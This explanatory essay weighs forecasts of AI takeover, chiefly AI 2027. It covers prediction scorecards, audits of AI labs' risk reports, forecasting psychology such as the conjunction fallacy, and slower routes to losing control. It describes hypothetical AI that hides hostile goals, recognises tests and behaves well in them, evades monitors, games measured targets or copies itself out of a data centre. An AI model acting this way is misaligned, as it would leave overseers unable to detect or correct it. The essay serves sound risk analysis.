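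The overall figure depends on how you average the predictions. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly advancing as fast as the story predicted. Grouping the predictions into categories first, so that computing power counts only once, lowers the figure to between 58% and 66%.

Suppose, for example, that the seven predictions about computing power were exactly on pace, and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, were at 50% of the predicted pace. The average of the 15 predictions would be 73%, but the average of the five categories would be 60%. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose to average the categories, which gives the lower score. They were much less sure what a given amount of computing power would achieve than how much of it there would be, so they didn't want computing power to dominate the score.

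An error in a published graph can change the result of a test. Lifland and Kokotajlo's original curve for METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete, in this case with 80% reliability, contained an error. Real progress ran at 0.66 of the pace predicted by that curve, but at 1.04 of the pace predicted by a central curve from the model they were using in April 2025. Anyone who wants to test a pathway later should therefore keep the calculations behind the published graphs, as well as the graphs.

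The short head start in the last row of the table is a problem at any pace of events. The committee's vote in *AI 2027* is decisive only because one company is well ahead. If several companies are within weeks of one another, the others can continue even if one company's committee votes to slow down. A single percentage for the pace of events doesn't show this.

### Scorecards by other people

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 of the predictions in *AI 2027*. Someone with no connection to the AI Futures Project posted it on LessWrong in April.

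| Status in April 2026 | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27 predictions, or 51%. Leaving out the nine that nobody can test yet raises this to 61%, and also counting the "emerging" ones as successes would raise it to 91%. AI agents gather the evidence for the tracker, and its owner approves every change of status. The owner also uses the AI Futures Project's grading as a reference point, so agreement between the two gradings is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

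The tracker's owner noticed that risks seemed to be arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software weaknesses in April 2026. The tracker matches this event with Agent-2, which appears in the story in early 2027, so it counts the event as roughly a year early. But FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review by a forecasting company, also matches Mythos with a sentence about Agent-1 becoming a good hacker in late 2025, which would make the event a few months late. Finding software weaknesses is also a capability, so Mythos is a slightly odd example of a risk arriving before the capability that produces it.

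FutureSearch's forecasters were the most cautious contributors to the original timeline forecast for *AI 2027*. A year later, their reviewer found an "unnerving number of parallels" between the story and events. In the story, for example, the leading company sidelines staff who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the Pentagon declared the whole of Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused some of its terms, and a judge blocked the decision. The two events are partly similar, but a reader who disliked the story could call this prediction wrong. The reviewer admitted that it is hard to measure how many of a story's details were right, or how nearly right they were.

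FutureSearch moved its forecast for AI that outperforms the best human coders from 2032 to 2031. That is a small change given so many parallels, and treating them cautiously seems about right to me.

### From behind the story to ahead of it

In September 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* estimated that events were running about one month behind the story, but noted that the predictions due by then were the easiest to verify. The forecasts still drifted later for the rest of the year, then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. They had concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling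 about every four months, instead of every five and a half.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90% of the story's. They had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so this figure doesn't measure quite the same thing as the earlier 65%. They also recorded some clear misses. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, which it does in mid-2026 in the story, and leading American companies had weaker security than in the story. The largest error was about public concern, which had not risen in the survey they were using, although they thought people were obviously paying more attention to AI than a year before.

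Then in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

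A surprise that large should make everyone less confident about the forecast dates, including the new ones. METR was itself unsure, and would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the observation that moved these forecasts most.

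Other forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The sceptics who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% were mainly superforecasters, so this is a reason to doubt any part of that estimate that relied on slow progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether fast progress would end in catastrophe.

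### What a correct early step is worth

The takeover in *AI 2027* depends on an AI with hostile goals, monitors that fail to stop it and people who keep using it anyway. Predictions about revenue and test scores can come true without any of those things.

*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a forecast with no takeover in it, overlaps with the early part of *AI 2027*. Both describe AI that does impressively well on tests but fails at simple tasks, and both predict trouble for programmers, which *My AI Predictions for 2027* attributes mainly to hype. They disagree about speed. *AI 2027* has AI overtaking the best human coders in March 2027, while *My AI Predictions for 2027* says AI won't outperform even most coders by the end of that year. One *AI 2027* author replied that he agreed with most of *My AI Predictions for 2027* as a description of the median case. He had thought there was only about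 a one in five chance of events moving as fast as in *AI 2027*.

METR's estimate now counts against the slower forecast, but fast AI progress can still end safely. All the predictions graded so far concern events before the two endings of *AI 2027* split, so they would fit both endings equally well even if they all came true.

Early successes can still matter to someone who doubted that progress would be fast. Suppose that person thought fast progress was 50% likely, and that takeover had a 10% chance if progress was fast and no chance otherwise. Their overall estimate of takeover would be 5%. If the scorecards convinced them that progress was fast, their estimate would double to 10%. Another correct prediction about revenue would not raise the estimate further, because revenue would also grow quickly if progress was fast but no takeover occurred.

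Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten* made much the same point about the successes of 2025. The early predictions mostly extended existing trends, while the later ones rest on a more controversial theory about AI improving itself. Events in 2026 have given that theory some support, but they haven't tested what goals the improved AI would have.

A better test would look for signs that distinguish a hostile AI from a cooperative one. For example, researchers could add random noise to the models that now help with safety work and see whether the models' results improve, as Agent-4's did. Researchers could also track whether those models still reason in readable English.

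It would help to decide beforehand which events would count for or against a pathway. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for an earlier essay of the same name, lists the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, and leaves the other four open or ungraded. If a takeover pathway came with a similar list, its supporters would find it harder to count every odd incident in its favor.

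### Checking the equations

EleutherAI's equations describe how much of the AI labour that builds new AI works against human oversight. They imply that researchers who re-examine an old model with newer audits will find more misbehaviour, because the model stays the same while the monitoring improves.

EleutherAI found this pattern in documents that Anthropic publishes with its models. The documents report each model's score for misaligned behaviour, from 1 to 10, on an automated audit called Petri, and later documents use newer versions of Petri. EleutherAI found that the same model's score tended to rise from one document to the next.

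This is encouraging, but many other theories would also predict that better audits find more. The newer audits also used different AI judges, which may have been stricter about borderline behaviour. EleutherAI had already used scores from the same kind of document to estimate how quickly developers fix faults, so this wasn't a test on entirely fresh data.

Four further predictions remain untested:

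- Newer audits will eventually stop finding more misbehaviour in an old model, provided they test it on the kind of AI development work it did at the time.
- Monitoring will be weakest for the newest models on tasks they have only just become able to do.
- A sudden failure of alignment will produce a visible hump in observed misbehaviour.
- Observed misbehaviour will bend upward as AI takes over more of the work, if people put no more effort into stopping it.

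The first of these would be the most useful to test, because it could show how much monitors used to miss. Suppose an audit in 2026 finds misbehaviour in 2% of a model's tasks. Later audits of the same model find 3%, then 3.9%, then stay at 4%. The true rate was probably about 4%, so the original audit caught about half of the misbehaviour. To repeat audits like this, developers would have to save old models, audits and realistic records of the work. Some of this would be difficult, because agents search the web and the web changes. The results would also come late, perhaps after several more generations of AI.

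A different problem with the upward bend is that people may change their safety efforts. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. If observed misbehaviour now stays flat, the equations may be wrong, or the extra effort may have worked. Researchers would need to measure that effort to tell the difference.

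### What tabletop exercises can test

Tabletop exercises can capture some of how people react, which equations leave out. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises that included elements of a loss-of-control incident, after members of a working group suspected that policymakers lacked even a general awareness of AI loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises revealed "a very real knowledge and perception gap" about the consequences. It is useful to find such a gap before an emergency, because officials who don't understand an alarm are unlikely to act on it quickly.

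The result is not evidence of whether such an incident will happen, because the organisers built the incident into the exercise. Similarly, players can show whether a government would disconnect a rogue agent, but not whether the agent could survive being disconnected, unless the organisers have outside evidence about that.

The AI Futures Project used its own tabletop exercises as material for *AI 2027*, so they can't independently confirm it. The share of runs that ended badly doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome, because players chose what the AI did. The wide variety of endings is more informative, because if different players take the same starting position to very different endings, the ending probably depends heavily on decisions that nobody can forecast from technical trends.

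Exercises could test warning signs more directly if some groups played a version with no takeover. Every group would get the same memo about a suspicious AI. In half the games the AI would be hostile, and in the other half the memo would have an innocent explanation that players could discover by investigating. Organisers could then count false alarms as well as missed warnings. They could also time each group's response and compare it with the three months the safety team has in *AI 2027*.

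### Asking outsiders to check the watchers

AI companies now make their own claims about how far along these pathways they are, and outsiders have begun to check those claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk from misaligned models is low. It says that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour would very probably have been noticed.

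Anthropic supports the second claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Each argument supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If the current models recognise tests and behave well in them, the test results are weaker evidence, and if earlier models did the same, so is Anthropic's experience with them. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

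In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

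Their doubt about the methods matters even if the conclusion is correct. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. A good method might give a verdict of "low" in 95% of safe cases and 5% of dangerous ones. That verdict would cut the 10% to about 0.6%. If the method gave the verdict in 60% of dangerous cases instead, the 10% would fall only to about 7%.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

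METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research. This makes the October reassurance look temporary. If the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, it may not stay low while AI is speeding up the development of more capable models.

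Cotra argues that the science is not yet ready for the audits of AI companies that people are discussing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them. Researchers could test a company's methods by trying them on a model secretly trained to misbehave. If the resulting report still rated the risk as low, outsiders would know to place little trust in the company's report on its real model.

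## Why detail makes a scenario seem likelier than it is

Observers can test a pathway only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. Someone who predicts that AI will take over by 2040 gives an observer nothing to check before 2040. If they add that agents will first copy themselves from a company's data centre to outside machines, the observer has a sign to look for. If they add that this will happen at a hosting firm in Rotterdam in March 2029, the observer could know by that April that the prediction was wrong.

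Each addition also makes the prediction less likely to come true. AI taking over after agents escape in Rotterdam is less likely than AI taking over at all, because it could also take over in many other ways. By the conjunction rule, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all.

Giving up some probability for detail is often worthwhile. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) points out that a forecast of 6–9% inflation may be more valuable than a forecast of 3–12%, although the second is more likely to be right. But adding detail to a prediction often makes people find it *more* believable.

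### Poland, floods and heart attacks

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

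Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with other events, including a flood that they asked students in Canada about. The averages are geometric means, so a few very high answers don't distort them much.

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Event alone | Event with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
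| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an event is once its cause has happened. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion, and this higher probability raises people's estimate that both will happen. The effect was smaller for oil, perhaps because people who imagine a large fall in consumption think of high prices anyway.

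Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. But many people do contradict themselves when they see both. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% wrongly chose the second. In another group, for whom the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, only 29% made the mistake. The link between age and heart attacks evidently caused many of the errors.

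Adding a motive can also make an event seem likelier. In another problem, the police were investigating a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. Students ranked four possible findings by likelihood, including that he was a drug addict and that he had killed an employee. 23% ranked the killing as more likely than the addiction. That rose to 50% when the wording said he had killed the employee to stop them talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the event, seems fairly likely in itself, and doesn't immediately come to mind.

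A good scenario writer looks for details that make an event easier to believe. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4 after hearing that DeepCent is only two months behind. This detail helps readers who couldn't imagine a committee taking such a risk see why it might. But a committee could also keep using a suspect AI because it was making money, or because its members didn't understand the memo warning about it. A vote to keep using the AI is therefore more likely than a vote to keep using it because a competitor is close behind.

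Some of the rise may be reasonable. A forecaster who had never thought of Poland learned from the question another way relations could break down. They should raise their estimate of a break from any cause to at least their estimate of the invasion and the break together. Similarly, someone might give AI takeover a 5% chance, read a takeover story, and give the story an 8% chance. One of those numbers has to change, but the conjunction rule doesn't determine which.

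Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce mistakes, so the results don't show how often people make them in ordinary forecasting.

### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an event can make it seem likelier even when the scenario gives no cause for it. Before the American election of 1976, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated a Carter victory as more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, even though the students knew they were only imagining a result they had been given.

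In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record, so the effect may be weaker for some kinds of prediction. Asking some students in both experiments to explain the result they imagined made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely when it is easier to picture.

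Gregory and colleagues later found that people asked to imagine winning a contest or being arrested came to think the event more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe. A vivid takeover story might therefore affect what readers do about AI as well as what they expect.

### Experts whose probabilities added up to 158%

Companies and governments often use scenarios to make people less sure of a single forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts, in a project that scored their predictions for almost 20 years. Around the time that Quebec was considering independence, he asked some of them about Canada's future. At first, their probabilities for a few broad outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. After they considered more specific stories, with different combinations of election results,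 referendum results, economic trouble and ill feeling, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, as Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, experts who apply one big idea to everything, from foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were generally more accurate, but they did worst in this exercise, where their probabilities added up to 209%. They could see how each story might happen, so they gave each one a higher probability. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss stories that didn't fit their theory.

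Scaling the probabilities down until they add up to 100% doesn't restore the original forecast. Suppose a fox initially gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. The fox then considers four stories of a break-up and gives each of them 20%, but leaves the chance of staying together at 80%, so the total is 160%. Dividing everything by 1.6 brings the total back to 100%, but raises the chance of a break-up from 20% to 50%, even though the fox has learned nothing new about Canada.

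In Tetlock's study, foxes who rescaled their numbers were no more accurate than hedgehogs. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), noted that the scenario exercise had raised the experts' probabilities for events that didn't happen. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was stronger for experts than for less specialised forecasters, for stories of change than for stories of continuity, and for more detailed stories. LeCompte also says there is limited evidence that such exercises reduce accuracy.

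A takeover story describes enormous change in detail, and its readers are often specialists who pride themselves on an open mind. A team that writes five takeover stories and one in which little goes wrong could easily repeat the foxes' mistake. CFG gave its scenarios no probabilities, which keeps arithmetic errors out of the text but doesn't stop readers from making them in their own estimates.

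Later work is more encouraging about scenarios. In a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run, some forecasters received less than an hour of scenario training a year. They learned to question their assumptions, consider the best and worst cases, and make their probabilities add up to 100%. *Better forecasting* (Collins) reports that the training improved their accuracy by about 10%, roughly as much as training in probability did. Thinking through scenarios can therefore help people who keep checking that their probabilities add up to 100%. Since the training taught several things at once, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the scenarios themselves.

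The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a more basic objection, which Collins discusses in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Gigerenzer argues that many of these biases disappear when people are asked how many cases there would be instead of how probable one case is. Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman, who disagreed about this, tested it with Barbara Mellers in 2001. Asking for counts was not enough by itself to remove the conjunction error. The error disappeared with some clearer wordings once the researchers also removed the irrelevant options from the list. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the results differently, but the experiments suggest that the error depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

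### The dates in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has most of the features that made events seem likelier in these experiments. It gives nearly every event a cause, a professional writer made the text more engaging, and it includes precise figures such as 300,000 copies of Agent-4 and a 6–4 vote. Critics say this vividness and precision make the story seem more authoritative than its evidence justifies. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal examined the forecasts behind the dates and found them badly flawed. Titotal didn't object to people building simple models, but did object to readers basing life decisions on one that covered such a small part of what might happen.

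Kokotajlo and his coauthors did present the story as one sample from a wide range of possible futures. They published their median dates, most of which were later than 2027, and included more cautious forecasts from FutureSearch.

Any scenario as detailed as an AI takeover story is improbable, including one that ends well. Improbability alone is therefore a weak objection to the takeover story. The story describes one possible path, just as a weather forecaster can draw one possible track for a hurricane without promising that the hurricane will follow it.

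Weather forecasters usually draw many possible storm tracks to show how far apart they are. *AI 2027* has two endings, and both follow from the same fast progress and the same hostile AI. Its title names a single year, with the range of dates left to the supporting material. Readers who remember only the story are likely to remember the less reliable part. The AI Futures Project has since published other scenarios, which helps, but readers have to find them.

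FutureSearch's review of the story shows how details can affect even a professional forecaster. Although a story is hard to score, the reviewer treated its parallels with real events as evidence for the later parts. Some of the parallels are relevant, such as an AI's ability to break into well-defended computers, which a takeover would probably require. But another, a $200 million contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon, makes the story feel real while providing little evidence about what goals an AI will have.

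The reviewer also noticed that China had played a much smaller part than in the story, and took this as evidence that China wouldn't have a major role. That is reasonable, but the reviewer had counted the correct predictions as evidence for the whole story and counted this miss against only one part of it. A reader who did this every year would become steadily more convinced of the story, almost whatever happened. In this case the effect was small, since the reviewer's forecast moved by only a year.

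### Predicting the end without the route

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares largely avoid this problem by not predicting the details. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build an AI far more intelligent than people, everyone will die, but they don't claim to know how or when. They compare this to an ice cube in hot water, which will melt even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. Similarly, an amateur playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

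The conjunction rule supports part of this argument. Takeover must be at least as likely as any particular route to it, so someone can reasonably be confident that takeover will happen while doubting every specific account of how. But someone who gives takeover a 90% chance must also give a 90% chance that at least one route works, even if they can't describe it.

The middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's book follows Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developer's control and eventually causes human extinction. They say that the real course of events would be different, and they use the story to make the danger easier to picture. Carroll's experiments suggest that picturing the danger will also make it seem more likely, even with that caveat.

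The main objection to predicting only the end is that nobody can check the prediction in time, since both quiet and alarming years are consistent with it. People trust the chess prediction because programs have beaten people in a huge number of games, and the ice cube prediction because physicists have tested the theory behind it. Neither kind of support exists for predictions about what happens when people build an AI far more intelligent than themselves. The objection applies equally to someone who is sure that people will always find a way to stop a dangerous AI but can't say how.

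Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that people can test some of their argument's premises without specifying a route to takeover. One premise is that developers can't reliably choose the goals an AI ends up with. The incidents of 2026 fit this premise, although most of the agents were recklessly pursuing the tasks they had been given. If developers learned to set an AI's goals reliably and could prove it, the argument would be much weaker.

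Even so, the premises don't show how far along events are. An observer who knows only the final outcome has no reason to be more alarmed by copies of an AI on outside machines than by a new chatbot. A policy of waiting for warning signs depends on knowing the route to that outcome, unlike the policy Yudkowsky and Soares want, which is for governments to stop anyone from building such an AI.

### Estimating the parts first

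Tversky and Kahneman found that small changes to a question could prevent many conjunction errors. They asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The table shows how many students gave a higher figure for the second group, which cannot be larger than the first.

| How they asked | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
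| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, after estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

The extra question that helped was about the *added* detail by itself. Someone judging *AI 2027* could estimate how likely it is that one company will be months ahead of its rivals before considering what that company's committee would do. They could also imagine 100 worlds like the present one and estimate how many of them would include each step. EleutherAI's simulations make this easier because people can count the runs.

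Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* says that breaking up a question helps to control biases, but only if the forecaster does it well. Estimating the parts separately can also make the answer too low, as in the multiple-stage fallacy. The same method worked much less well on some of Tversky and Kahneman's other problems. Even after they explained the logic to people who had read a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, many still thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

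### Writing the rival story

A second remedy is to write a safer future in as much detail as the takeover. A safer counterpart to *AI 2027* would need its own company, dates and committee. The company's safety team might add noise to the AI, see no improvement in its performance, and trace the alarming probe readings to a fault in the probes. The committee would vote to continue, and ordinary life would still be going on in 2030.

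Carroll's results give some support for describing both outcomes, since the students' expectations moved towards whichever candidate they imagined winning. He didn't have anyone imagine both, so it is a guess that the two effects would cancel out. Tetlock's results suggest that they might not, because imagining scenarios made change seem likelier by a larger margin than it did continuity, so a future in which little changes may need more space than a takeover.

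Setting the total probability of takeover before writing any stories would be safer. Someone who gives takeover a 10% chance could divide that 10% among five takeover stories, with some left over for routes they haven't thought of. Adding a sixth story would then mean lowering the probabilities of the other five. If writing the stories led them to notice a real danger they had overlooked, they could raise the 10%, but they would have to do it openly and lower the chance of a safe future by the same amount.

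Two detailed stories also make it easier to find questions that would distinguish them. Tetlock and the political scientist J. Peter Scoblic proposed writing clusters of such questions for each scenario, to get early indications of which future is emerging. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) gives a pandemic example with two scenarios, one in which life returns to normal fairly soon and one in which the virus lasts long enough to damage globalisation. To help distinguish them, forecasters could estimate the chance of distributing an effective vaccine by the following spring. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus, similarly combines scenarios with forecasts, concentrating on the factors that are both important and uncertain.

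### Saying beforehand what would count against it

People change their minds less than they should when a forecast fails. By Tetlock's calculation, foxes moved 59% as far as the rules of probability required and hedgehogs moved 19%, though some hedgehogs became more confident. If a failed prediction should cut someone's confidence in a theory from 60% to 20%, a typical fox would go down to about 36% and a typical hedgehog to about 52%.

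Forecasters whose predictions failed said that the event had almost happened, that it was still coming and only the date was wrong, or that it had been better to be safe than sorry. Takeover forecasts are especially open to the excuse about dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjust the timeline of *AI 2027* when events run slower than the story, which is sensible if only the speed was wrong. But if a missed date always leads to a new date, there needs to be some other way to show that the pathway is wrong.

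Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose that rival schools of thought agree in advance how much each result should change their views, and keep scorecards that encourage them to keep to the agreement. This is a proposal, so it doesn't show that people would do so, but it would at least let others see when they hadn't.

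For a takeover pathway, the agreement could be about an audit. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that the AI doing most of a company's research has hostile goals, and thinks a clean audit is four times as likely if it doesn't. A clean result should then lower their estimate to about 6%. Writing this down first makes it harder to claim afterwards that the clean result only shows how well the AI hides. If they instead believe a hostile AI would pass as easily as an honest one, they should say so before the audit starts, because it can't test their pathway.

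## Routes that the chosen pathway leaves out

A clean audit of a company's AI should lower people's probability estimate only for the pathway it tested, in which that AI has hostile goals. But people looking at a diagram of a danger tend to forget how much it leaves out.

### The car that wouldn't start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment on this that the three had published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh labelled "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees missing three of the six named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many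 of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

Anyone who noticed what was missing should have added its share to "other". The researchers also tested car mechanics with about 15 years' experience.

| Group | People | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
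| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first group of students with a shortened tree, "other" should have grown sixfold but didn't quite double. Most of the missing share went to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics did better, but they still gave "other" less than half of what they should have. There were few mechanics, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but didn't adjust fully.

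In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Someone who has read a single takeover story could therefore overrate the route in the story and underrate the total risk from the others.

A team that watches for AI takeover using a fixed list of routes can make the same mistake with its time. If it divided its time the way those first students divided their 100 failures, it would spend 86% on the listed routes and 14% on everything else, even if nearly half the danger came from unlisted routes. Adding a line for "other" wouldn't help much, since the students had one, so someone has to be assigned to look for what the list leaves out.

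AI monitors can have a similar weakness, as OpenAI's did when it underrated severe cases whose category was missing from its instructions.

Slovic and colleagues also list kinds of pathway that experts tend to miss, including harm that builds up slowly. People had long known that coal mining caused accidents, for example, but were slow to discover that acid rain from burning coal damaged lakes and forests. Some routes to losing control of AI are also slow, and a story about one rogue system would leave them out.

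### Losing the ability to measure what we want

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described one slow route in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. Developers can train AI to improve anything they can measure, but much of what people want is hard to measure. City officials want less crime, for instance, but the easiest thing to count is reported crime. An AI rewarded for lowering that count could prevent burglaries or make them harder to report.

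At first people notice such problems and choose a better measure. As AI takes over more of the work, they rely increasingly on AI to tell them how things are going, and it gets harder to notice when the measures no longer track what they were meant to. This can happen without any AI having a secret plan, and people may lose control gradually rather than on a particular day.

The warning sign is a gap between the measure an AI is rewarded for and an independent check that it can't influence. If reported burglaries fall by 30% while a household survey finds as many victims as before, something is wrong with the reports. A single gap is weak evidence, because people were gaming targets long before AI. It would be more worrying if gaps in unrelated fields kept reopening after people closed them.

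Christiano's essay also describes a faster route. Training may happen to favour AI systems that seek influence, and these systems behave well as long as good behaviour keeps them in use. Then, during a disruption such as a war or natural disaster, many of them fail or turn on people at the same time, and society can't recover because it depends on them.

In engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when one cause disables several systems that were meant to be independent. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. For AI, an observer could count how many hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the same few models before any crisis occurs.

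### Institutions that stop needing people

A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and a company needs workers. This gives ordinary people some power over both. If AI did all of that work, people could lose that power without any change in the law.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues examined this kind of disempowerment in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that the economy, culture and the state could each stop serving human preferences because their incentives had changed. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

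In *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, a short article for the Future of Life Institute, Eisenpress (2024) describes some steps that outsiders could see. Companies appoint AI managers because competitors that have done so are winning. Political parties let AI shape their platforms and influence their choice of candidates for the same reason. These steps would be much more public than anything Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, but they would also be legal and often popular, so it is hard to say at what point someone should raise the alarm.

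Two obvious measures to watch are wages as a share of national income and the share of tax revenue that comes from people's work, but both can fall for reasons other than AI. Wages lost ground in several rich countries well before AI did much work, and some governments already get most of their revenue from oil. A better sign might be whether people can still change things by objecting. If strikes stop having any effect, or a ministry can't reverse an AI's decision because no one left on the staff knows how to do the job, people have lost influence they used to have. The defence ministry whose supply system drifted from its commanders' intentions is a small example.

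This route doesn't have to end in AI takeover. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can lose it without AI gaining it. If AI ran a country's food supply in a way that nobody understood, and the supply broke down, people would go hungry even though no AI had power over them. An observer who only checked whether an AI had taken charge would miss this loss of control.

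### People who use AI to seize power

An AI that obeys perfectly could help somebody take over a country. That would not strictly be an AI takeover, since a person would hold the power, but it could be just as hard to reverse. "How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world", a 2025 post from AI Futures Project, describes this kind of takeover. The group's earlier story, *AI 2027*, comes close to it even in the happier ending, where a committee of ten to twenty people controls an obedient superintelligence.

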